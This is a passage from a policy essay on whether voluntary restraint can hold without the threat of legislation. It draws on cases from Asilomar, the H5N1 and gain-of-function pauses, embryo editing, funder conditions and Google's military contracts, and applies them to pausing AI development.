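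In July 1974, Berg's committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

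Berg's committee had set no penalty, but a defector would have risked his standing in a small field whose members met constantly, and perhaps his grants, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of the work. The terms also made compliance fairly easy. The committee had called for an international meeting early in 1975, so nobody was giving up the experiments indefinitely, and nobody would fall behind if everyone waited. The people asking for restraint were also giving something up themselves. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose experiments had opened up the field, signed the appeal too.

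Professional pressure can also work against caution. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how in 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, hesitated to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to precautions. After a talk, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, approached Lewis and listed ways he could force him to hand over the viruses. Lewis sent samples the next month. NIH eventually adopted the precautions he wanted, but a less stubborn scientist might have dropped the matter.

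The moratorium ended at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 27 February 1975, when about 150 scientists voted to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the hazard. Four or five opposed the final statement, including Watson, who had helped call for the moratorium. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for government-funded laboratories.

Congress was not considering a law during those seven months. Time's *Doomsday* dates Senator Edward Kennedy's first hearings to two months after Asilomar. The bills that followed all failed. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), New York's governor vetoed one in 1977 after biologists lobbied him, and Kennedy's bill died in a House committee.

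But the scientists did have the law in mind. On the last evening at Asilomar, a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold them liable for accidents and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to reach an agreement by noon the next day. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later statement that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The moratorium is therefore weaker evidence against the common view than the absence of a bill suggests.

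For Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, though, fear of legislation was an argument against restraint. He worried at Asilomar that the scientists' own recommendations would become law. He was partly right, since newspapers and politicians took up the subject after the scientists announced that it was dangerous. If a public pause convinces legislators to act, a scientist who wants to avoid legislation might prefer to say nothing and carry on. The usual account of a legislative threat assumes instead that restraint makes a law less likely.

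### The H5N1 pause, 2012–13

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for humans in flu research. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, and the editors held the papers while officials and scientists argued. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended until 23 January 2013.

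The journals ultimately withheld nothing. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after reading revised versions of the papers. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Editors want important papers, and there were respectable arguments that the findings would help detect a pandemic early. Refusing to publish also could not have prevented a laboratory escape, since the viruses already existed by the time the editors saw the papers.

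A defector would have upset colleagues and, more seriously, the NIH, which had funded both groups. No legislature was close to banning the experiments, but governments were heavily involved. American rules already controlled who could possess the virus. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent out his revised paper. In March 2012 the US government announced new reviews for risky research that it funded, and when the pause ended, scientists with American money still had to wait for more rules. The researchers had good reason to expect intervention if they carried on as before, even without a new statute. (The US government imposed a funding pause of its own on similar work from 2014 to 2017.)

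The pause also required less sacrifice from its most prominent participants than it might seem. They gave up a year of follow-up experiments, but they had already obtained the results that made them famous, and they still published them.

### He Jiankui and the limits of condemnation

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Leading scientific bodies had said for years that the technique wasn't safe enough for pregnancies. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, no journal printed his paper on the twins, and his university dismissed him. A court then sent him to prison for three years and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. It also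 emerged that a third child had been born.

All of this came after the births, so the restraint failed here. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, and some had advised against them, but they didn't alert the public. A profession that relies on its members to notice misconduct also needs them to report it, but these scientists had no clear duty to do so and nobody obvious to tell.

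Chinese guidelines from 2003 already barred the use of edited embryos for pregnancies but carried no serious penalty, and China made the practice a specific crime only after the scandal over He Jiankui's gene-edited babies. The court convicted He of practising medicine illegally because he had no doctor's licence, so most of his punishment came from a law written to stop unqualified people from treating patients.

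It is hard to tell how much colleagues' disapproval and the prison sentence have each held other scientists back since then. A 2026 column reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group wary of embryo editing, describes scientists who privately favour editing embryos but are too timid to say so, and who no doubt remember what happened to He.

Laboratory work on embryos that nobody intends to implant should be a better test of voluntary restraint, because it is legal in the United States when privately funded. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities. If so, the agreement was loose, since scientists at Oregon Health & Science University studied embryo editing for years. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted a paper on editing embryos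 with a more precise technique. Komor thinks this work may have broken the agreement, especially if other scientists accept it. Egli says that an ethics board reviewed the work and that he has submitted the paper to a journal. The journal's editors will therefore help settle the norm when they decide whether to publish, and they have no obligation to uphold the old one.

### A publication rule that changed what companies did

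Drug companies could once run several trials of a medicine and publish only the favorable ones. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would consider a trial only if the sponsor had entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling from July 2005, and sponsors had until 13 September that year to register trials already under way.

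Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the US government's registry, found that the number of entries rose 73% between May and October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714. Companies were among those that complied, and some that had been hiding their drugs' names behind vague descriptions began to provide the names.

There was some legal pressure here too. A 1997 American statute already required companies to register some trials of treatments for serious diseases, though officials barely enforced it. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing unfavourable results, and members of Congress introduced a bill for wider registration. But Congress didn't pass such a law until 2007, and the surge in registrations came around the editors' deadline, so the publication rule probably caused most of it.

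Later compliance was much weaker. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 323 trials published in 2008 in three fields of medicine. Researchers had properly registered fewer than half of them, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome, and had not registered 28% at all. Even among the properly registered trials, the published outcome differed from the registered one in about a third. Editors compete for papers, and an author rejected by one journal can usually try another.

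The rule had power over companies because an article in a respected journal helps persuade doctors to prescribe a medicine, even though a company can get the medicine approved without publishing. The editors also asked for little, since filling in a form gives competitors only a little information. Cancelling a trial could mean losing the drug, and there is no reason to think that a threat of non-publication would have made a company do that.

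### Companies that don't need to publish

Withholding academic credit hardly reduces a company's gain when that gain comes from sales. An embryo-editing company, for example, would earn its money from prospective parents. A journal's refusal to publish its work would embarrass the company, but it could still sell the service, and it may even prefer to keep its methods secret from competitors.

Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three American start-ups that appeared in 2025 hoping to edit embryos. Bootstrap Bio stopped operating in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics closed in early 2026. Professional disapproval had little to do with either failure. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict.

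The third, Preventive, says it is researching whether editing can be safe, and has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. It promised to operate only in the United States and to obey the law. But that same month, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reported that Tie sees state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal prohibitions. In September, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that the company was testing its technology on cells and hoped to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

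The main obstacle to the clinical use of edited embryos in the United States is a clause that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any clinical study of such embryos. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the clause has "held a line". Scientists' disapproval did not keep people from founding embryo-editing companies. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, one biologist told the audience that with enough funding they could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

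Still, the companies want scientific respectability. Manhattan Genomics recruited a prominent fertility doctor as an adviser, and Preventive has one of the inventors of an advanced editing technique. Scientists also control some of the tools. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses several of the best editing methods, and its licences forbid their use for heritable changes in humans. A company that needs those methods can't avoid this condition by declining to publish. To enforce it, however, the institute would have to discover a breach and then sue, perhaps in a foreign court.

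### Journals and AI developers

AI companies need journals even less. Their revenue comes from people who use their models, and they announce new models on their own websites. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and how the company had trained it, citing both competition and safety. For commercial reasons, AI companies now practice some of the secrecy that Szilard wanted, but it doesn't slow the work inside the companies, and it makes a breach of a pause commitment harder to detect.

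OpenAI also tried to encourage restraint in publishing while the field was still fairly open. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because people might misuse it. By August two recent graduates had built and released a similar model. Like Joliot-Curie, they broke no agreement they had made and faced no penalty. OpenAI released its own full version in November.

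Of the six tests, journals and the large AI conferences do best on coverage, because researchers from both America and China submit papers to them. They do badly on most of the others. Their editors and organisers have not agreed that anyone should pause, and they would learn of a breach only if the developer chose to describe it. Peer review takes months, about as long as one leading company's advantage over the next lasts. The penalty is also far too small for a company, since losing a conference paper matters very little compared with losing its place at the frontier. Publication matters more to individual researchers, who may want a public record of their work before they change jobs, so a rule against papers from developers that break their commitments could make it slightly harder for those developers to recruit.

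It is difficult to judge from these cases whether voluntary restraint would survive government opposition, because the government accepted it in both. In 1940 officials were content to let physicists censor themselves, and in 1974 NIH supported the moratorium. Journal editors are private and work in many countries, so a government would struggle to order them all to publish something. But a developer with official support wouldn't need them to publish anything.

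### The case for an AI profession

Informal professional standing doesn't restrain AI researchers much better at the moment. Almost every prominent geneticist thought He Jiankui had behaved badly, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether training a more powerful model is wrong, and a job at a leading company raises a researcher's status. An open letter in March 2023, signed by tens of thousands of people including some eminent computer scientists, asked for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading developer paused in response. Most of the signatories had no such training run to stop, whereas Berg and his colleagues were giving up their own experiments when they asked others to do the same.

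AI developers also need no licence, so no professional body can bar them from practising. One remedy would be a licensed profession whose members' duties override their employer's instructions. In the United States, a licensed engineer must approve the plans for many kinds of building, and an engineer who approves dangerous plans can lose the right to practise. An equivalent for AI might require a licensed person to sign the safety assessment before a company starts a large training run or releases a model. The signer would have to refuse if the company hadn't met its own published conditions, and report any pressure to sign anyway. A board independent of the companies would investigate complaints and could suspend the licence.

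This would address several weaknesses of a pause commitment. The signer works inside the company and can see what outsiders can't. She has to decide before training starts, while restraint can still take effect. Her incentives also differ from the company's, which may gain billions of dollars by going ahead. She gains only her share, and if she loses her licence, no competitor can hire her to do the same job. A company could replace one signer who refuses, but if all the companies draw on the same small group of experts, they can't easily replace the whole profession. A duty to report would also have given the scientists who knew about He's plans somewhere to take their concerns.

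Professional duties need a standard to enforce, however. An engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold and another can check the calculation, but nobody can yet calculate the risk from an AI model in that way. Anthropic and METR found it hard to agree even on whether a capability threshold had been crossed. A disciplinary board would struggle to find a signatory negligent when competent people disagree that much. It could begin with duties that are easier to judge, such as not concealing test results, not misdescribing a model to evaluators and not signing without seeing the evidence. Those duties wouldn't force a company to pause, but they would make it harder to pretend that the conditions for a pause hadn't been met.

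Professions tend to protect their own members, and most people qualified to sit on a licensing board would have worked for the companies or hope to. An American licence wouldn't bind Chinese developers unless China adopted something similar.

The largest difficulty with a compulsory licence is that it requires a law. That law would be less ambitious than one ordering companies to pause, because legislators would only have to decide who may sign safety assessments and what happens to people who sign dishonestly. But a government that wanted faster development could block it or later weaken it. Developers could start without legislation by promising that only members of an independent body will approve their safety assessments. This promise would take little effort to make and would give the profession time to develop its standards, but a company could withdraw it as easily as Anthropic withdrew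 its original pause commitment. Expelling a member would matter only once someone the company depended on, perhaps a large customer or an insurer, refused to accept an assessment without a member's signature.

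## Conditions attached to research money and investment

A funder can impose restraint earlier than a journal can, because scientists need money before they start an experiment but publish only after they finish it. The funder writes the restraint into the terms of the grant, which the scientist and her university promise to follow. It then checks compliance, for example by auditing laboratories or making the university set up a committee to review experiments. If the funder finds a breach, it can stop paying and may refuse new grants for years.

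The penalty is much larger when the funder can withdraw money from the whole institution. Suppose, using invented figures, that a private donor offers a virologist $2 million for an experiment that her university's main funder forbids, and that the funder has a 5% chance of finding out. If she would lose only her own $3 million in grants, the expected loss is $150,000, so she would accept the offer if she considered only money. If the university would lose $200 million a year for five years, the expected loss is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million. Most of that loss would fall on the university, which therefore has a strong reason to find out what she is doing. The university can also inspect her laboratory at any time, which makes detection more likely.

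A funder may hesitate to use such a penalty, though. Cutting off a large university would stop hundreds of projects that had nothing to do with the breach, and the funder exists to pay for research.

The best-documented funders are government agencies, which are a hard case for the common view. They are part of the state, but they can attach conditions to a grant without a new statute, so a condition isn't in itself a legislative threat. This distinction matters less when one agency funds nearly all the work in a field, because researchers who refuse its money then have to leave the field.

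### The NIH guidelines from 1976

In June 1976, sixteen months after the Asilomar meeting, NIH issued guidelines that prohibited some recombinant DNA experiments and set containment levels for others. The guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors (NIH 1976). The other federal agencies that funded such research then agreed to require the same of their own grantees, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson 1982). A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its funding. This mattered greatly because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, according to the National Library of Medicine.

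NIH relied heavily on institutions to police themselves. Until November 1980, it required them to send written certification that the riskiest 15 to 20% of experiments complied with its guidelines. A Senate report in 1978 found that most researchers had followed the guidelines conscientiously but that others had substituted their own judgement of what was safe. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, written for Congress in 1981, drew no firm conclusion about compliance. The few violations on record could mean that the system worked or that people were not noticing or reporting the rest.

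The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, but most complied voluntarily. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of no evidence that companies had broken them, though little effort went into looking for violations. It pointed out that NIH had no power to enforce the guidelines against companies and, as a promoter of research, was unlikely to pursue them aggressively.

The threat of federal legislation probably explains much of the early cooperation by companies, which NIH's money didn't reach. In 1977 four congressional committees held extensive hearings on recombinant DNA. The proposals ranged from licences for laboratories to a total moratorium until somebody had assessed the risks. Time reported that the coming federal law would probably restrain industry laboratories too. A company that caused a scandal that year would have given the bills' supporters their best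 argument.

The threat then faded. Two major bills got through their committees, but neither reached the floor of either chamber before that Congress ended. In January 1980 a senator introduced a much milder bill that would only have required companies to notify the government of their work, and Congress did not act on it. Yet in July 1982 Johnson still described most companies as complying. As with the European recycling agreements, the restraint seems to have outlasted most of the threat that helped to start it.

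Companies also gave up far less by following the guidelines in 1982 than in 1977. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for some experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain altogether. Companies had legal reasons to behave well too, because anyone who wanted to sell a drug made with recombinant DNA would need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which had announced in 1978 that it intended to propose its own rules. The companies' behaviour is therefore only modest evidence against the common view.

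The evidence from grantees is stronger. In 1981 the biologists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The next year, NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, and they are still a condition of NIH grants. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them, after nearly 50 years, with a policy that covers all biological hazards. The funding condition therefore lasted for decades after the bills of the 1970s failed, although NIH kept removing restrictions that scientists no longer thought necessary.

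### The pause on virus experiments and its successors

In October 2014, after several safety incidents, the US government stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new abilities. The pause covered work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* still allowed scientists to study naturally occurring strains, unless they expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

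Yoshihiro Kawaoka, one of the two scientists behind the H5N1 experiments of 2011, had government approval for more work on how the virus spreads. He told NPR (2014) that he would pause that work, and that he needed NIH's guidance on whether the pause covered some of his other projects.

The U.S. government stopped relevant work it was funding under contracts, but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. A funder has the most power before it promises the money, so if it wants to be able to stop a project halfway, it should say so in the original terms.

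In 2017 the government replaced the pause with guidance that let agencies fund such experiments after extra review. It later wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records.

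The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for suspending federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research and ending federal support for it in countries such as China. It also made the penalties much harsher. Every federal life-science grant was to include a term under which a recipient that broke the rules could immediately lose its current funding and be ineligible for new grants for up to five years. The government could attribute a scientist's breach to her employer.

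The permanent version of the policy, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bars agencies from funding work likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible germ or a revived extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. A single review panel, separate from the funding agency, considers doubtful cases.

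Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and each year the panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say a proposal does not. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly comes under the policy must stop and report it within 24 hours. Universities that receive federal life-science money must also look for such research funded by others and report it annually. These rules make breaches much easier to detect than they were under the older guidelines.

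But harsh penalties for breaking vague rules can also stop useful research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article, reports that 40 projects NIH suspended in 2025 were to stay suspended under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics. Others concerned antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. The university in the invented example, with $1 billion to lose, might well refuse a useful tuberculosis project because of a very small chance that officials would later object.

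Microbiologists also disputed whether withholding money was the right response. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease.

Since 2014, US officials have paused this research, allowed it with review, planned broader review, suspended it again and finally banned federal funding for much of it. The latest changes made the restraint stricter, but the next president could loosen it without Congress's approval. A private foundation could keep its conditions in place longer, though few fund anything close to NIH's share of a field.

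### Funders and mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth consistently uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Scientists worry that immune systems would fail to recognise it and natural predators could not digest it, so it might spread unchecked.

Funders once supported research on mirror life. The EU, the United States and China all funded related projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to discuss what the US National Science Foundation should fund, and mirror bacteria were among their strongest candidates, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 MIT Technology Review article.

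In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been trying to make mirror life, called for that work to stop. AAI (2025) reports that, in a 299-page analysis of the risks, they asked funders to commit to not supporting such research and scientists to pause it.

Several American funders have confirmed that they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life, or have told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In July 2026, the US government included the creation of mirror organisms in its list of research that agencies may not fund. No government had passed a law against the work by September 2026, and some scientists thought a ban would be premature. Even so, BBC Science Focus knew of no group still trying to make a mirror organism.

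The restraint on making mirror bacteria seems to owe little to fear of legislation. The scientists changed their minds about the danger, and funders made it harder for anyone who disagreed to go ahead. But the restraint is recent, and those taking part have given up little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes mirror bacteria as having no substantial benefits by most accounts, and experts think making one would take another 10 to 30 years. Somebody would have to pay for that long, difficult work with no product at the end, so a funder's refusal matters a lot.

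Related research will be harder to restrain. Individual mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and a company might pay to develop them regardless of NIH's position. At the end of 2025, a group of experts called the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that other kinds of research might inadvertently make mirror life easier to create.

### People who have other money

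A condition on a grant restrains only people who need the grant. The U.S. government concedes in a footnote to its 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a further statute. In 2025, Trump had told officials to draft a legislative proposal if they lacked the authority to control privately funded work. The same limit applies to embryo research in the United States, where scientists can lawfully edit embryos with private money.

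The rules for buying synthetic DNA are a particularly clear example. Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to specification, and somebody could use such an order to build a dangerous virus. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy under which anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders and verify their customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks.)

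The condition can also affect some orders that the funder doesn't pay for. A supplier with both funded and private customers may screen every order, perhaps because running two systems is a nuisance. But NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Such a supplier can undercut its more careful competitors. The funder's condition has left some companies wanting a law, because they bear a cost that their rivals can avoid, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market.

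Whether funding conditions can replace the threat of legislation depends on how much of the field relies on one funder, or on several that agree on the conditions. In 1976, NIH came close to being that single funder for molecular biology. No research agency has that position with the leading AI developers, which get their money from investment and sales.

### Public grants and AI

The US government has been reluctant to use grant conditions to restrict AI, even where it worries about biological risks. Its 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. The policy applies once a scientist proposes to build something dangerous that a computer has designed. Officials will convene a group to monitor developments in the computational work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s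 new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

Stricter terms on public grants could still affect university laboratories and the people they train, but would do little to stop a large company from training its next model.

### Investors and lenders

Investors look more promising at first, because AI developers need a great deal of their money before the models earn anything. An investor could pay in instalments, releasing each one only after an independent auditor confirms that the developer is keeping its pause commitment. A lender could write the same condition into a loan. The public might not learn of these conditions, since such contracts are often confidential.

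Investors attach conditions to AI funding when they care about something. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure itself as a more conventional for-profit business by the end of the year. That condition protected SoftBank's returns, but an investor could have written one about safety in much the same way.

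There is a simple argument that investors will usually want speed. Suppose a developer would be worth $100 billion if it and its rivals all paused. If it goes ahead, it has an 80% chance of being worth $200 billion and a 20% chance of a disaster that makes it worthless. If it pauses alone, its rivals overtake it and it is worth $30 billion. It owes its lenders $50 billion, and the shareholders own whatever is left. (These figures are invented too, and leave out interest.)

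| What the developer does | Expected value of the company | Lenders' share | Shareholders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses together with its rivals | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Goes ahead | $160 billion | $40 billion | $120 billion |
| Pauses alone | $30 billion | $30 billion | $0 |

The shareholders want to go ahead, despite a one-in-five chance of ruin, because they collect all the gains from success and can't lose more than they put in. The lenders would rather have everyone pause. They get back $50 billion at most, so a spectacular success is worth no more to them than a modest one, but they lose everything in a disaster. Still, they prefer going ahead to having only their borrower pause, because they can't recover the whole loan if it pauses alone. A lender's caution is therefore useful only if rivals are also restrained. Anthropic gave this problem as its main reason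 for dropping its pause commitment.

The example also leaves out people who own no part of the company. If the disaster kills strangers, neither group of investors pays for any harm beyond what the company is worth.

The best counterargument is that investors with shares in most large companies, such as pension funds, should want all AI developers to slow down if the danger is serious. These investors gain little when one developer takes customers from another, and a catastrophe would damage their whole portfolio. The argument is sound but incomplete, because they may also be counting on AI to raise profits across the economy, and a slowdown would delay those profits. A fund that campaigned for restraint would also bear the cost itself while all the others shared the benefit, so the investors have a collective action problem of their own.

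Investors may still value a short pause if it prevents an expensive security failure, which might help explain why Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its six-week delay.

### Cloud and chip suppliers

The companies that supply computing power can see more than investors can. Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the data centre operator knows how many a customer is using. The operator may not know what the customer is training, or whether the customer has met its safety conditions. But it would notice if a developer that claimed to have paused all large training runs was still using every chip it had rented. The operator could also cut off access within hours, penalising the developer before the training finished.

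These suppliers have little reason to want a pause, because they earn money when customers use their machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to AI developers, own stakes in some of them and build models themselves. If Google refused to serve a competing developer for safety reasons, the developer would suspect that Google wanted to get ahead. Google also designs its own chips and could keep training its own models. A chip maker that refused to supply one American company would not necessarily restrain the others, and Chinese developers can increasingly use domestic chips.

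Suppliers might be more useful if developers asked for the restraint themselves. A company that made a pause commitment could authorise its cloud provider to report any large training run to an independent auditor, and to suspend the run if the auditor found that the company had not met its own conditions. The provider would not have to judge the danger or favour a pause. The arrangement would be weakest for developers that own their data centres, since they would be reporting on themselves. Other developers could still withdraw, but a contract requiring a year's notice would prevent them from doing so as quickly as Anthropic rewrote its policy.

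## Employees who refuse the work

A cloud provider can count the chips a developer uses, but the developer's staff know what the chips are for, how the safety tests went, and whether anybody moved a threshold after seeing the results. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, so the company would struggle to hide a breach from all of them.

If a company breaks a voluntary commitment, employees can also set it back by quitting. The company needs months to replace a skilled engineer, and the newcomer needs more months to learn its systems. The company loses more when several people leave a team together than when they leave one at a time, because nobody stays behind to teach their replacements.

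In AI research, a few people account for much of this cost. In 2024 Google struck a deal, reportedly for $2.7 billion, to license a start-up's technology and bring back its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two researchers who had left Google to start it. The payment covered more than the two researchers, but hardly any company would spend even a hundredth of that amount to keep an ordinary engineer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Shazeer was leaving again.

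### What an objecting employee can do

Most employees who object to a project start by protesting, such as by signing a letter or speaking up in a meeting, while they keep working. This barely disrupts the company, and managers can ignore it unless they take it as a warning of something worse.

Resignation, disclosure and refusal each affect a different part of the condition for restraint to hold, p × L > G. Resignation adds to L, the loss that follows a breach. Disclosure, which means telling outsiders what the company is doing, raises p, the chance that somebody notices the breach. Refusing a particular task lowers G, the gain from the breach, because the company gets the result later or not at all.

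A few employees can have more influence by refusing a task the company needs them for than by signing a petition. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers had declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's data from other networks and would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. Managers postponed the feature.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, was less well placed to slow military work. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she began in August 2025 by urging colleagues to discuss Google's cloud contract with Israel. She also shared news articles in internal channels, and said that those containing the word "genocide" disappeared under a rule against aggressive language. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle,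 2026) reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced a classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. She resigned in October and criticised Google publicly, though her contract forbade it. Her own project was about running electricity grids more efficiently, so no military work slowed down when she stopped.

An employee who resigns can also no longer see what the company does next. She can tell outsiders only what she knew when she left, and in AI that knowledge goes out of date within months.

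### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts identify objects in drone video. Google tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. In March 2018 Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract.

About 4,000 employees then signed a letter telling Google to stay out of "the business of war", and over 700 academics wrote in support. Nearly a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would finish the 18-month contract in March 2019 and not renew it, but she made no promise about other military work.

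Google made that promise six days later, when it published its AI Principles. It said it would not build weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, citing the principles and its lack of some certifications.

The press had made the contract public, so p was already 1 and Google only had to compare L with G. Its executives described Maven as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept found that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. The table shows how much each departure would have had to cost Google to outweigh that revenue if a dozen people left or 200 did (5% of those who signed the letter).

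| Revenue at stake | Cost per departure needed if 12 leave | Cost per departure needed if 200 leave |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million (the contract as executives described it) | $750,000 | $45,000 |
| $250 million (one year of what they hoped for) | $20.8 million | $1.25 million |

Losing a senior engineer might well cost $750,000 in recruitment and delay, so a dozen resignations could roughly cancel out the revenue from the small contract, but not the large one. Fewer resignations would cancel out the profits, which are lower than revenues, but a dozen would probably still be too few for the large contract. The dozen must have mattered mainly as a sign of how many other employees might resign, or how many candidates might turn down a job at Google.

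The work continued because Palantir, a software company willing to serve military customers, took over Google's part of Maven. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* puts Palantir's involvement since then at $13 billion. Employees who only wanted to avoid helping with drone strikes got what they wanted, but those who wanted nobody to build the system did not. A pause on AI development requires that nobody else take over the work.

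### How long the pledge lasted

Google kept its weapons pledge for almost seven years, until 4 February 2025. During that time, Congress was not about to restrict military AI, and the government would have been glad to see Google break the pledge. This is some of the best evidence so far that a restraint can last without a legislative threat, and even against the wishes of officials. The pledge still allowed other military work, though, so Google gave up less business than it might have. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

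When Google removed the pledge, it cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Competition had increased, and Google's employees had less power to object. There had been no threat of a law, so the common view that a restraint fails when such a threat fades does not explain the removal.

Some of what Google's employees won in 2018 may have survived. On 11 February 2026, Google told the government that it was leaving a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms that obey spoken commands, although it had advanced to a later round. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google had set up such reviews to apply its 2018 principles.

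### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

Two months later Google made a much larger concession. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how Alex Turner, a research scientist there, tried to prevent it. He wanted Google to refuse any military agreement without firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it might if a few people it could hardly replace were ready to quit.

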